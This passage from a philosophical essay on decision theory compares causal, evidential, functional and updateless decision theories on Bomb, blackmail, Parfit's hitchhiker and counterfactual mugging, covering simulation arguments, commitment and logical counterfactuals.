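Suppose she is disposed to take Right and considers switching to Left. If she is the simulation, the switch saves the real chooser $100. If she is real, it costs her D − $100. At even odds, the switch is worthwhile only if D is less than $200, so she should take Right.

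Suppose instead that she is disposed to take Left and considers switching to Right. She is almost certainly the simulation. If she switches, the predictor puts a bomb in Left, and the real chooser, who is disposed to take Left, burns to death. Switching would save her life if she were real, but the chance of that is one in a trillion trillion. So she should take Left, however terrible burning is, because either choice risks someone burning to death.

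| What she is disposed to do on seeing a bomb | Her chance of being real | Effect of switching if she is simulated | Effect of switching if she is real | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | About one half | The real chooser saves $100 | She burns to save $100 | Take Right |
| Take Left | About one in a trillion trillion | The real chooser burns | She pays $100 and lives | Take Left |

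CDT therefore has two stable answers. Each is "ratifiable", which means that an agent who expects to give it has no reason to change her mind. (Choosing more or less by the toss of a fair coin is ratifiable too, since she would be indifferent between the boxes. But the slightest lean towards either box makes that box better, and she would have about one chance in four of burning.)

The economists Piccione and Rubinstein proved a result in 1997 that explains half of this, and Cooper and colleagues build on it. When exact copies account for all the dependence on the agent, the policy with the highest expected value in advance is always ratifiable for a CDT agent who follows Generalised Thirding. In Bomb, that policy is Left unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But a ratifiable policy need not be the best one. Cooper and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which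 one twin chooses twice, forgets her first choice before making the second because her memory of it is erased, and tends to follow the other twin's policy. The other twin has three ratifiable policies, one of which is the worst she could adopt.

### What two stable answers mean for the July reply

An agent who sees the bomb and concludes that she is in a simulation may well be right, but only because she is going to take Left. A critic who sees the same bomb and intends to take Right has an even chance of being real. The critic follows the same decision theory and the same rule for self-locating uncertainty, and it is rational for her to pay the $100. Neither is mistaken about where she is, and both are equally embedded in their world.

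So the possibility of being simulated makes it reasonable for someone already disposed to take Left to do so, but it doesn't give the critic a reason to acquire that disposition. To argue that the critic has the wrong disposition, the July reply would have to compare the two policies by their value in advance. That is the updateless argument, which recommends Left whether or not anyone runs a simulation.

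The possibility that she is a simulation does make it easier for the agent to believe that she will take Left. Suppose that before looking, she is 99 per cent sure that she would take Left if she saw a bomb. If nobody has simulated her, seeing one should make her almost certain that she is about to take Right, because taking Left would mean that the predictor had made an extremely rare mistake. If somebody has, she should still be about 98 per cent sure that she will take Left, and 99 per cent sure that she is the simulation, because a simulated agent can see a bomb and take Left without the predictor having made a mistake.

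EDT gives only one answer. If the agent learned that she had taken Left, she would conclude that she was almost certainly the simulation and that the real chooser's chance of burning was about two in a trillion trillion. If she learned that she had taken Right, she would expect the real chooser to lose about $100. She therefore takes Left, unless burning is worse than losing fifty trillion trillion dollars. In Bomb, EDT recommends Right, as MacAskill does, only if she is sure, or very nearly sure, that she is real.

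### When Omega may not have run a simulation

A commenter on *FDT only applies to embedded agents* pointed out that a predictor doesn't need a simulation to make a forecast, and the description of Bomb* doesn't include one. A defender can answer that the chooser still can't be certain the predictor didn't run a simulation, and very little doubt is enough for this reply to work.

Let h be the probability, before she looks, that Omega has made a conscious simulation of her, and let ε be Omega's error rate. If she is disposed to take Left, her chance of being real after she sees the bomb is ε ÷ (h + ε). With h at one in a million, this is about one in a million trillion. Halfers agree, since almost nobody disposed to take Left sees a bomb in a world without simulations. CDT still recommends Left as long as h is greater than ε.

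No ordinary evidence could reduce h that far, not even Omega's working papers, since the simulation might include them. This is a reason to reject the addition "but you know you are not in a simulation", as the July reply does, and it doesn't depend on the claim that embedded agents can never know such things. But it helps only an agent disposed to take Left, because an agent disposed to take Right, with the same one-in-a-million doubt, is practically certain that she is real.

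The chooser may also suspect that Omega is a fraud who puts a bomb in every Left box, and this doubt counts against Left. Let m be the probability that she is right. A real chooser disposed to take Left would then see a bomb with probability of about m, and CDT recommends Left only if h is greater than m. Most people who saw a bomb would think a trap much more likely than that they were a conscious simulation in someone's forecast, so they should take Right.

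The July reply avoids this because Bomb* rules out fraud and murder, so m is zero. But its author accepts that stipulation while refusing the stipulation that the chooser is not a simulation, which would make h zero. The chooser has a reason to take Left only if the writer of the case may rule out traps but not simulations. If the writer may rule out both, the chooser is real and Omega has made its one mistake, and if the writer may rule out neither, the chooser should worry about traps first.

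Cooper and colleagues suggest a bolder answer, that the chooser should identify with the prediction even if nobody has literally simulated her. Something might count as a copy of her solely because of how it behaves, and an accurate prediction matches what she does. They extend this to less accurate predictors by treating each as if it sometimes ran a simulation. For example, a predictor with 75 per cent accuracy is as accurate as one that tosses a coin, simulates the chooser on tails and guesses on heads. A thirder would then give herself one chance in three of being the simulation and a halfer one in four, and a chooser who follows CDT takes one box in either case.

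The same method works for a predictor who uses rough notes and is right 51 per cent of the time. Such a predictor is as accurate as one who simulates one chooser in fifty and guesses about the rest, so a thirder has one chance in 51 of being simulated. Under CDT, taking one box then has an expected advantage of about $18,600 over taking both.

This is an ingenious way to get CDT to agree with the best policy, and Cooper and colleagues prove that it works whenever the prediction varies smoothly with the probability that the agent takes each option. They also show that if the prediction can jump suddenly, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs works in every case. But the approach is much less convincing as a description of what she should believe, because she can tell that she is not a page of the predictor's notes. Neal would conclude instead that she should take both boxes when no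 simulated person exists.

### Simulations without experiences

If the simulation isn't conscious, as Bentham's Bulldog stipulates, the chooser can know that she is real without standing outside the universe or seeing Omega's records.

A functionalist would reject the stipulation. If consciousness depends only on how a system works, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's deliberation has experiences, and stipulating otherwise doesn't change that. But Neal assumes functionalism without arguing for it. If it is false, he notes, an accurate simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. A chooser who knows that she isn't a zombie would then know that she is real, and he thinks she should treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes. The July reply also depends on functionalism or something like it, but doesn't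 mention it.

One of the blogger's readers gave a different answer, which works even if the model is unconscious. If a predictor reads what the blogger has published and imagines how he would think, the imagined blogger will begin by declaring that he is conscious and therefore not a simulation. He will then take both boxes, so the real blogger will find box B empty.

This shows that the blogger's reasoning can cost him money, but not that it is mistaken. When the real blogger says that he is conscious, he is right. The predictor has only imagined somebody saying the same words, and since that person doesn't exist, nobody is wrong. The reader has given a reason to want a different policy before the predictor starts predicting, and a two-boxer can accept that reason without doubting that he is real.

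### Simulations that care only about themselves

All these calculations assume that a simulated chooser wants the real one to do well. Bentham's Bulldog objects that decision theory usually takes agents to be self-interested. He says that if he were the algorithm, he would care about the algorithm and not about someone in the outside world.

Wei Dai, who devised a close relative of FDT called updateless decision theory, worked out what this means for Bomb. A chooser who is selfish in an "indexical" way cares about whoever she turns out to be. If she is the simulation, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right, which leaves CDT with one stable answer instead of two. This holds even if her chance of being real is one in a trillion trillion, because nothing counts in favour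 of Left.

Updateless decision theory can't yield this advice, because it assigns values to complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't identify which of the people in it is "me". In effect, the theory makes her altruistic towards her copies. Wei Dai saw this as a problem for applying the theory to humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not for designing AI systems, which need not have them. Another participant replied that a selfish chooser would want to commit to Left before she opened her eyes. Wei Dai agreed, but thought that without that commitment it would be rational for her to take Right. He didn't know how to argue against her choice unless somebody could show that something was wrong with her values.

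Neal accepts that a chooser with no concern for her original should decide as if she were real. EDT and CDT then disagree about Newcomb's problem as usual, with EDT recommending one box and CDT two. But he doubts that such indifference is coherent, because a simulated chooser has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and never knows that she is simulated. Also, since every person changes from minute to minute, someone who cared only about "me" and not about people very like her would have no reason to care about her own future.

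The last step needs more support, because a person can care about what happens to her later without caring in the same way about a duplicate. Tomorrow she will remember today and carry out the plans she made, but the real chooser won't remember what a simulation experienced or carry out its plans after it has ended.

Neal doesn't need anything so strong, though. At even odds in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking one box if the simulated chooser cares more than a thousandth as much about the real chooser's money as about her own. In Bomb, an agent disposed to take Left needs only a trillionth of a trillionth of the usual concern. Most people care more than that about strangers. The objection works only if the chooser is completely selfish, or almost completely. The critics are entitled to imagine such a person, since a theory of rational choice is supposed to apply to people whatever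 their preferences.

### Which of the critics' cases it reaches

The July reply works best for the original Bomb, which includes a simulation. If the simulated chooser sees a bomb, is conscious and cares even slightly about the real chooser, an agent disposed to take Left can do so without expecting to burn. Schmied's Bomb*, from *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, doesn't specify how Omega makes its forecast. The reply therefore applies to Bomb* only if the agent may suspect a simulation but not a trap, and it no longer applies if the problem states that Omega used notes.

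In the leg case the simulation argument is stronger than in Bomb, at least until Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation is unconscious. Suppose the agent is disposed not to cut, and wakes to face the decision. A real person with that disposition wakes only once in a thousand times, so she is very probably the simulation, and by cutting she could wake the real person. Refusing is therefore not stable under CDT. Cutting is stable if she values waking more than about twice as much as her leg, leaving aside any pain the simulation would feel. But she would have to believe that the thirty years she remembers may have been part of a forecast. If the simulation is unconscious, she knows that she is real and has no such reason to cut.

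Schwarz's blackmailer is good at predicting people, but nothing suggests that he creates conscious copies of them. As in Bomb*, refusing to pay is stable under CDT only if the victim's chance of being a simulation is greater than the blackmailer's error rate. If he is wrong about one person in a thousand, the victim would need to think it more than 0.1 per cent likely that she is a conscious figure in his imagination. Schwarz is sure that he isn't such a figure himself, which seems reasonable.

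The idea that the chooser might be a simulation does not apply to Procreation, because nobody forecasts the son's choice and so there is no simulation for him to be in. Cooper and colleagues' bolder suggestion might let the son identify with anyone who decides as he does, but he would then have to take seriously the possibility that he is his own father, and he knows that he is not.

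## Should a choice be judged before or after the evidence is in?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* relies on the idea that the chooser might be a simulation, although FDT doesn't need that idea, as one reader of the post told another. The post explains the idea with a thought experiment called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, puts a sleeping agent in one of two identical white rooms. When she wakes, she may take a box. It holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking it has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. The post argues that it makes no sense to ask whether she should take the box if the coin landed tails, because she can't know how it landed.

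Counterfactual mugging has the same payoffs if Omega asks for $100 after tails and the reward after heads is $10,000. If Omega simulates the agent to find out whether she would pay, an agent who hears that the coin landed tails may be in a simulation that Omega is running because it landed heads. The post concludes that she doesn't really know how the coin landed, and it takes the same view of the agent in Bomb.

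But suppose Omega examined her brain without simulating her. She would then know that the coin had landed tails and that paying would cost her $100 for nothing. Anyone who still wants her to pay has to argue that she should pay despite knowing this. Abram Demski argues this in his reply to MacAskill.

### The prior that defines the problem

In comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski proposes to judge a choice by its expected value under the prior, meaning the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. He takes this standard from updateless decision theory, which he considers a more concrete illustration of what FDT is meant to achieve. An updateless evaluation compares whole policies by their value in advance, and the agent then keeps to the best one whatever she sees. The value of a policy π is

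EV(π) = Σ over x of P(x | π) × E(V | x, π)

Here x ranges over the observations she might make, P(x | π) is the prior probability that she makes observation x if her policy is π, and E(V | x, π) is the utility she should then expect.

MacAskill, who had seen this criterion in Demski's notes on a draft, offers a counterexample. An agent used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones. She has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility under her prior, but she should obviously choose hummus.

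Demski answers that she should apply the prior to policies. Suppose she was 70 per cent sure in advance that she would prefer avocado. A policy of always choosing avocado gets her the better sandwich with probability 0.7, whereas a policy of choosing whichever she turns out to prefer gets it every time. The second policy is better even under the prior, and following it now means choosing hummus.

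An updateless agent therefore does use evidence. How she would respond to finding that she prefers hummus affects only one term of the sum and does not change the probability of that finding, so she can maximise each term separately, as an agent who updates on her evidence does. In Bomb, however, how she would respond to seeing a bomb determines whether the probability of seeing one is nearly 1 or nearly 0. In counterfactual mugging, the coin's probabilities are fixed, but what she would do after tails changes what she receives after heads. The two ways of judging a choice can disagree only when how she would respond to one observation affects the probability of that observation or what she receives after a different one.

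Demski demands that every decision problem come with a way of putting agents into it, which he calls a "construction". The construction is meant to supply the prior. MacAskill starts his story when the bomb is already in view, but he also describes a predictor with an error rate. Demski thinks this entitles FDT's defenders to consider the other ways things could have gone. If MacAskill had described only a box with a bomb in it and a box that costs $100, the problem would have been the same for CDT and EDT but very different for FDT, which would have recommended Right. Demski would even accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs limited to agents who had no uncertainty in advance.

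On this view, the agent who burns is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The bet was a good one even though she lost.

But the gambler placed her bet before the dice fell and can't take it back, whereas the agent in Bomb already knows the outcome and can still withdraw for $100. A casino that matched the agent's situation would read its customers' minds and offer such good odds only to people who won't withdraw if they lose. Anybody would want to be the sort of person it admits. The dispute is about what a customer should do if she has been admitted, has lost, and finds that she can still withdraw.

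### What the policy is worth in Bomb

As before, ε is the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and D is the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. She takes the Left box if it is empty, so her possible policies differ only in what she does if it isn't.

- If she would take Left on seeing a bomb, she loses something only when the predictor errs. Her expected loss is ε × D.
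- If she would take Right, she pays $100 unless the predictor errs and leaves Left empty. Her expected loss is (1 − ε) × $100, which is almost exactly $100.

Left is therefore the better policy if D is less than about $10²⁶, which is roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years at its present size.

If a trillion trillion people had each policy, then among those who would take Left, one would burn on average and the rest would pay nothing. Nearly all of those who would take Right would pay $100, about $10²⁶ in total. But if we count only people who see a bomb, everyone who takes Left burns, while taking Right costs only $100. Both comparisons describe the same history. Demski's construction explains how people come to be looking at a bomb, but it doesn't settle whether to average over everybody the predictor assessed or only over those who see one.

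FDT's advice also depends heavily on the stakes. If D were $10 million, roughly the value American regulators typically place on preventing a death, Left would be the better policy only if the predictor erred less than once in 100,000 cases. With the 99 per cent accurate predictor of Newcomb's problem, Left would be better only if burning to death were no worse than losing $9,900, so FDT would recommend Right to practically everyone.

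An agent who considered burning infinitely bad would take Right however small the error rate was. But few people treat death as infinitely bad in everyday life. Driving a mile in the United States carries a risk of death of about one in a hundred million, and people drive more than a mile to save much less than $100.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post by a supporter of a modified FDT, criticizes thought experiments that set an enormous loss against a trivial one, because fear tempts readers to choose the safe option and obscures the intuition the case is supposed to isolate. The complaint seems fair, although critics can reply that a theory should also give good advice when the stakes are high. Two other cases have the same structure with less lopsided stakes.

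### The driver and the blackmailer

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver judges with 99 per cent accuracy whether a man dying in the desert will pay her $1,000 in the city, where she can't force him to pay. Being left in the desert would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

If he would pay on arrival, his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If he would not, the driver rescues him only when she misjudges him, and his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Being someone who pays is better as long as the driver's accuracy is at least slightly above 50 per cent.

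Under both CDT and EDT, he should keep his money once he is in the city. If he foresees this while still in the desert, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, yet most think that an agent should take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure, since in each a million dollars' worth of benefit goes to people who would afterwards give up $1,000. They suggest that people may judge the cases differently because of which images are vivid, or because of the moral overtones of cheating a rescuer. If the moral explanation is right, the hitchhiker case is weaker support for FDT, because a CDT agent who cared about fairness or gratitude would also have a reason to pay. A cleaner test would replace the driver with an automatic car that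 makes the same offer and shreds the money. The case for paying then feels weaker, though paying has the same effect on the passenger's chances of rescue.

Mechanical blackmail resembles Bomb more closely. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the information within 24 hours unless the agent wires her $1,000. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts the agent will pay.

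Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. An agent who would pay always receives the demand and loses $1,000. One who would refuse receives it with probability 0.0009 and then loses $1,000,000, so her expected loss is $900. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to an agent who is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her.

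The break-even error rate is $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011 per cent, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110 in expectation. They probably meant 0.11 per cent, at which refusing costs $1,100.

The same calculation applies to Schwarz's blackmailer, who wants only $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing him only if he misjudges fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz stipulates that his blackmailer is extremely good at judging who would refuse, but no human blackmailer is likely to be that accurate.

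| Case | FDT's advice | Cost of following it, once there | How often its followers bear that cost | Error rate at which the advice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | $1,000 | 99 times in 100 | Just under 50 per cent |
| Mechanical blackmail | Refuse | $999,000 more than paying | 9 times in 10,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| Bomb | Take Left | Burning to death to save $100 | Once in a trillion trillion | About $100 ÷ D |

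Each side's principle treats these cases alike. The advice in the table always has the higher expected value when judged in advance, and is always a known loss with nothing to gain when judged once the evidence is in. Someone who thinks that the passenger should pay even the automatic car, but that the agent in Bomb should take Right, needs a further principle, perhaps one about how much a person can ask of her later self.

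Yudkowsky and Soares add two arguments for judging in advance. The first is that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to take one box if someone warned them they were about to face the transparent Newcomb problem. If binding oneself is rational, they argue, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one were bound, without the trouble and expense of binding oneself. The second is that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B, although a rational agent should never expect information to make her worse off. They think both arguments get their force from a simpler one, that people who follow FDT end up with more of what they want.

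### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Critics can accept every calculation above and still deny that the agent should take Left. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines what counts as success, from a decision procedure, which is what someone should follow to succeed. In chess, the criterion is checkmate. A player who thought about nothing else would do badly, so she follows rules such as not bringing her queen out too early.

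He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which decision procedure would serve an agent best over her lifetime. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival. The best procedure also depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his child followed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such a world as unfair because it punishes people for their theory rather than their actions, though they concede that they have no exact definition of a fair problem.

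MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which applies the test of expected utility to anything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can tell what she is like. Likewise, the hitchhiker should become someone who will pay, but paying will still be irrational when he does it. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition and the act are different things and only the disposition is rational.

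Bentham's Bulldog argues that it is better to be someone who won't give in to blackmail, but that once the threat has arrived, it is rational to pay $100 to avoid ruin. Schwarz accepts that people who take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem usually end up far richer, but he still calls their choice irrational.

These verdicts rest on the view that people weigh several possibilities because they don't know which is actual. Before the agent looks, the possibility that Left is empty deserves nearly all the weight if she is disposed to take it. Afterwards she knows that it is not empty. She no longer has any doubt to hedge against, so caution can't justify still giving that possibility nearly all the weight. An updateless agent gives up something valuable in the world she is in for the sake of worlds she knows are merely possible, and the critics see no reason why she should care about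 those.

Demski replies that global CDT supports FDT more than MacAskill admits. Global CDT can evaluate an algorithm's output on a given input, among other things. For an algorithm facing Bomb, "Left" is the best output if changing that output also changes what the predictor's copy returns. So global CDT approves of Left as an output and Right as an act, but the agent can do only one. Demski thinks that the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best acts, and that carefully distinguishing these levels doesn't refute this.

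He also sees an asymmetry between the theories. If CDT and EDT agents could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious fault in CDT. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

MacAskill could reply to Demski that the agent has only one instance of the algorithm left to decide for, because the predictor's copy finished running long ago, and CDT evaluates what her act can still bring about. An output can, without contradiction, be best across all the places where it occurs and disastrous in one of them. But this reply also has a drawback, since the hitchhiker must regard paying as a mistake, although he is alive only because the driver could see that he would pay.

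Global CDT and FDT also differ about when a disposition is worth acquiring. Suppose a predictor examines someone on Monday and arranges the boxes accordingly, and on Tuesday she reads about cases like Bomb for the first time. Under global CDT, she may have reason to become a person who takes Left, because other predictors may examine her later. But global CDT gives her no reason to take Left when she faces the boxes arranged on Monday, because nothing she does on Tuesday can causally affect Monday's forecast. Under FDT, she should take Left in both cases, provided that Monday's forecast depended on how she would reason when she saw the bomb.

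### A theory of commitment

In the post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Schmied assigns FDT to a separate subject, "commitment theory", and so can defend FDT while still calling it irrational to take Left.

He starts with a blackmailer who makes a threat only if he predicts that it will succeed. Everyone agrees that the victim should commit beforehand to refusing, if she can. Because similar situations will arise, he asks his readers to make a general commitment that covers them all. He calls this "the great commitment" and then says that anyone who has made it has, for practical purposes, become an FDT agent. The remaining research is to work out exactly what the commitment covers.

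He points out that people already do this on a small scale. Someone who resolves in the evening to get up early may keep the resolution in the morning, even though she would rather stay in bed. He says it is an empirical question whether anybody could keep such a resolution in front of a live bomb. In his monologue for Bomb*, the agent reaches for Right but stops with her hand inches away because she can't bring herself to betray her past self.

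Christopher Meacham had already proposed something very similar in *Binding and its Consequences* (2010), which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act. Schmied considers it the academic theory closest to FDT and thinks it gives the same advice as his own proposal, apart from any differences over counterfactuals. But Meacham's theory evaluates acts, so it implies that taking Left is rational, the claim Schmied hopes to avoid.

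Philosophers have also debated whether a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that she carries out a plan that conflicts with her current preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that she can. Some of them hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan once it is made. That may suit the early riser, but almost anyone would reconsider when faced with a bomb. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and count an act as rational if it follows from a beneficial way of deliberating. This is close to the reasoning behind FDT, and MacAskill's objection also applies to it, because even the best available procedure can produce some bad acts.

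Schmied thinks his proposal improves on global CDT because it covers situations that nobody prepared for. For example, an agent may never have formed a disposition about counterfactual mugging, and Omega may use a long-settled fact instead of a coin. Once she learns the fact, she has nothing to gain by paying, according to CDT. Under the great commitment, she should still ask what she would have agreed to before she knew it.

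He also calls the commitment "tautologically good", but that holds only for predictions that nobody has made yet. The woman whom the predictor examined on Monday gains nothing causally by committing on Tuesday to take Left when facing that predictor, and she may burn as a result. Schmied replies in a note that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail to tell whether they would make the great commitment or adopt FDT outright. That is true of real people, but in Bomb* Omega may have made such a prediction. If someone first thinks about commitment while she is looking at the bomb, the proposal gives her no reason to commit then.

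A commenter objected that Schmied was backing away from the dispute over the meaning of "rational". The commenter thought that winning this dispute mattered more than making FDT's advice palatable. Until a more elegant account of rationality had been ruled out, the commenter did not want to concede that people should make their future selves irrational. Schmied doesn't regard commitment theory as his final view. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he describes it as a mundane and uncontroversial place to begin the discussion.

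*FDT only applies to embedded agents* raises a different objection, that the commitment version is incompatible with embeddedness because it doesn't change how its readers see themselves. This seems mistaken. Schmied's argument requires an agent whose brain is a physical system, whose thoughts on one day affect what she does on another, and whom a predictor can study in advance. Those are features of an embedded agent. The July reply's actual objection is to the agent's belief that Omega has made a mistake, but that belief involves no contradiction.

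### Bomb as a game

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* explains the disagreement by treating the predictor as another player. It distinguishes a straight predictor, who forecasts what will happen and acts on the forecast without the agent seeing it, from a counterfactual predictor, who forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Newcomb's problem has a straight predictor, while its transparent version, Parfit's hitchhiker and Bomb with an informative note have counterfactual ones.

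The post compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for its return. Attacking a company that refuses to pay wastes effort and attracts the police, so the extortionist first predicts how the company would respond. The extortionist attacks companies that would pay and nearly always leaves alone those that would refuse. Once in a trillion trillion cases, the extortionist wrongly predicts that a company would pay, and the company refuses and loses its data. According to the post, refusing is a good policy despite this loss, and players of games often accept a loss in one branch in return for gains in the others.

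The comparison makes refusal easier to understand, but it brings in a motive that Bomb lacks. A company that refuses after an attack may deter the next extortionist, whereas MacAskill's agent is alone in the universe and faces no further predictions. Game theory doesn't clearly favour FDT either. Demski notes that Left is the optimal strategy if we draw Bomb as a one-player game, with the predictor's possible errors as moves made by chance. To get CDT's answer, we must also require the strategy to be the best one from each later point in the game onwards. Game theorists often impose this requirement because it rules out threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. The July post acknowledges that the dispute about honouring commitments that no longer benefit the agent is among the oldest in game theory, and its author doesn't think the word "rational" can settle it.

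The post also proposes a modified theory, pragmatic FDT, that works in four steps.

1. The agent finds the act that CDT recommends and calculates its expected utility.
2. She looks for processes elsewhere in the world that probably match her own decision process, using ordinary methods such as testing, inspection and a predictor's track record.
3. For each match, she finds the policy that would be best if her choice also settled what the matching process does. She weights its value by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her choice, as CDT does.
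4. She adopts the best such policy if it beats CDT's act, and falls back on CDT if none does.

The weighting in the third step matters a great deal in Bomb. Suppose that before she looks, the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in every Left box. A policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about D ÷ 1,000, so it beats paying $100 only if burning to death is less bad than losing $100,000. The stipulated error rate of 10⁻²⁴ barely affects the result. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* made the same point about agents who are unsure of the rules, adding that "always take Right" is then usually the correct policy, and a boring one. So even when judged in advance, Left is the better policy only for someone who trusts the predictor far more than anyone could reasonably trust a real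 one.

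## Objections that remain when the agent is embedded

The calculations for Bomb, blackmail and the hitchhiker all assume that the agent knows what depends on her decision function. Some critics of FDT doubt that there is a fact about what depends on that function. They accept that the agent is part of her world and that others can predict her, so their objection can't be dismissed on the grounds that it assumes an unembedded agent. If they are right, FDT gives no definite advice in Bomb or any other case.

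### Supposing that arithmetic is different

Philosophers usually explain claims about what would have happened in terms of possible worlds. On the account of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if she had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true because the glass breaks in the worlds most like ours in which she drops it. But an impossible supposition holds in no possible world, so every conditional that begins with one is trivially true. Suppose the agent's function in fact returns "one box", so that it is impossible for it to return "both boxes". Then it is true both that box B would be empty if the function returned "both boxes" and that it would be full, so the agent can't use these conditionals to compare her options.

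In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches the same result by considering how mathematicians argue. To prove there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

MacAskill tries to picture the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he ends up with a world with no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value. If the agent has to imagine such a world for every output except the one her function returns, comparing the outputs is useless.

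One of Schwarz's two further worries concerns probabilities. An agent who supposes that her function returns "both boxes" must remain certain of basic arithmetic, or she couldn't calculate anything. But basic arithmetic implies that the function returns "one box". A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so her probabilities are now incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility theory from simpler constraints on preferences, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem applies only to suppositions that keep probabilities coherent.

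His other worry is about what the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT recommends Left in Bomb. If she also supposes that it gives different advice in Newcomb's problem, she might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent doesn't have to answer such questions in general, only to work out how a predictor's forecast would differ, which people do fairly well. The graph in their formula also deals with MacAskill's empty world, because setting the variable for the agent's function to "both boxes" changes only what lies downstream of it, and no arrow runs from that function to the existence of atoms. But this doesn't explain what makes one graph right and another wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering the structure of such dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT, and Levinstein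 and Soares agree that the theory needs a fuller account of them to succeed.

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood at all, when she could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines following other functions and imitates the best one. They rejected it because the predictor has modelled her actual function. For the prediction to match the choice she imagines, she would have to imagine that the model of her actual function behaves like a model of a different one, so she would again be supposing something impossible.

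That answer is incomplete for some cases. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's brain on Monday. If her brain had been different then, ordinary causation would have made the scan different too. The same reasoning can apply to Bomb, blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker, without anyone having to imagine that a false statement of arithmetic is true. It can't apply to the twin prisoner's dilemma, because a change in one twin's brain would not change the other's. The objection is therefore strongest in cases where, according to FDT, choices are linked without any causal connection.

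### Does causal decision theory have the same problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT also requires agents to imagine the impossible, because it asks them to vary their physical act while holding fixed the output of the function that produces it. Schwarz questions whether CDT asks this. When a CDT agent considers taking one box, he thinks, she imagines a world in which her decision function returns "one box", which is possible because she might have computed a different function. He adds that the detailed versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't appeal to impossible propositions when they evaluate ordinary options.

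Demski argued in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that CDT can't easily avoid considering mathematically impossible actions either, "because physics is math". If the laws of physics and the state of the world determine what an agent will do, then it is mathematically impossible for her to do anything else. He thought a CDT agent should still be able to make decisions if the universe turned out to be a mathematical structure, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed.

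A commenter replied that physicists often describe a system by its state and a rule for how that state changes. They can use the rule to work out what would follow if the state were suddenly different, without assuming any false mathematics. Someone, apparently Demski, accepted this in a later comment and withdrew the argument.

Demski also made a point about evidence that still holds. CDT, like FDT, starts from a graph, and somebody has to find out which graph is right. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot changes its move, the other player's move changes too. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls both players than to discover that they run on separate computers. Ordinary tests for causation could therefore produce the arrows that FDT needs. But, as Demski admits, they would do so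 by accident, which might not give FDT a principled foundation. CDT is still better off, because Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence.

Being embedded makes this objection harder to answer. Like the five-and-ten problem, it arises for Emmy but not for Alexei, because Emmy's world already contains her program and perhaps copies and models of it. Demski and Garrabrant note that models of agents like Alexei tend to leave out self-referential reasoning altogether.

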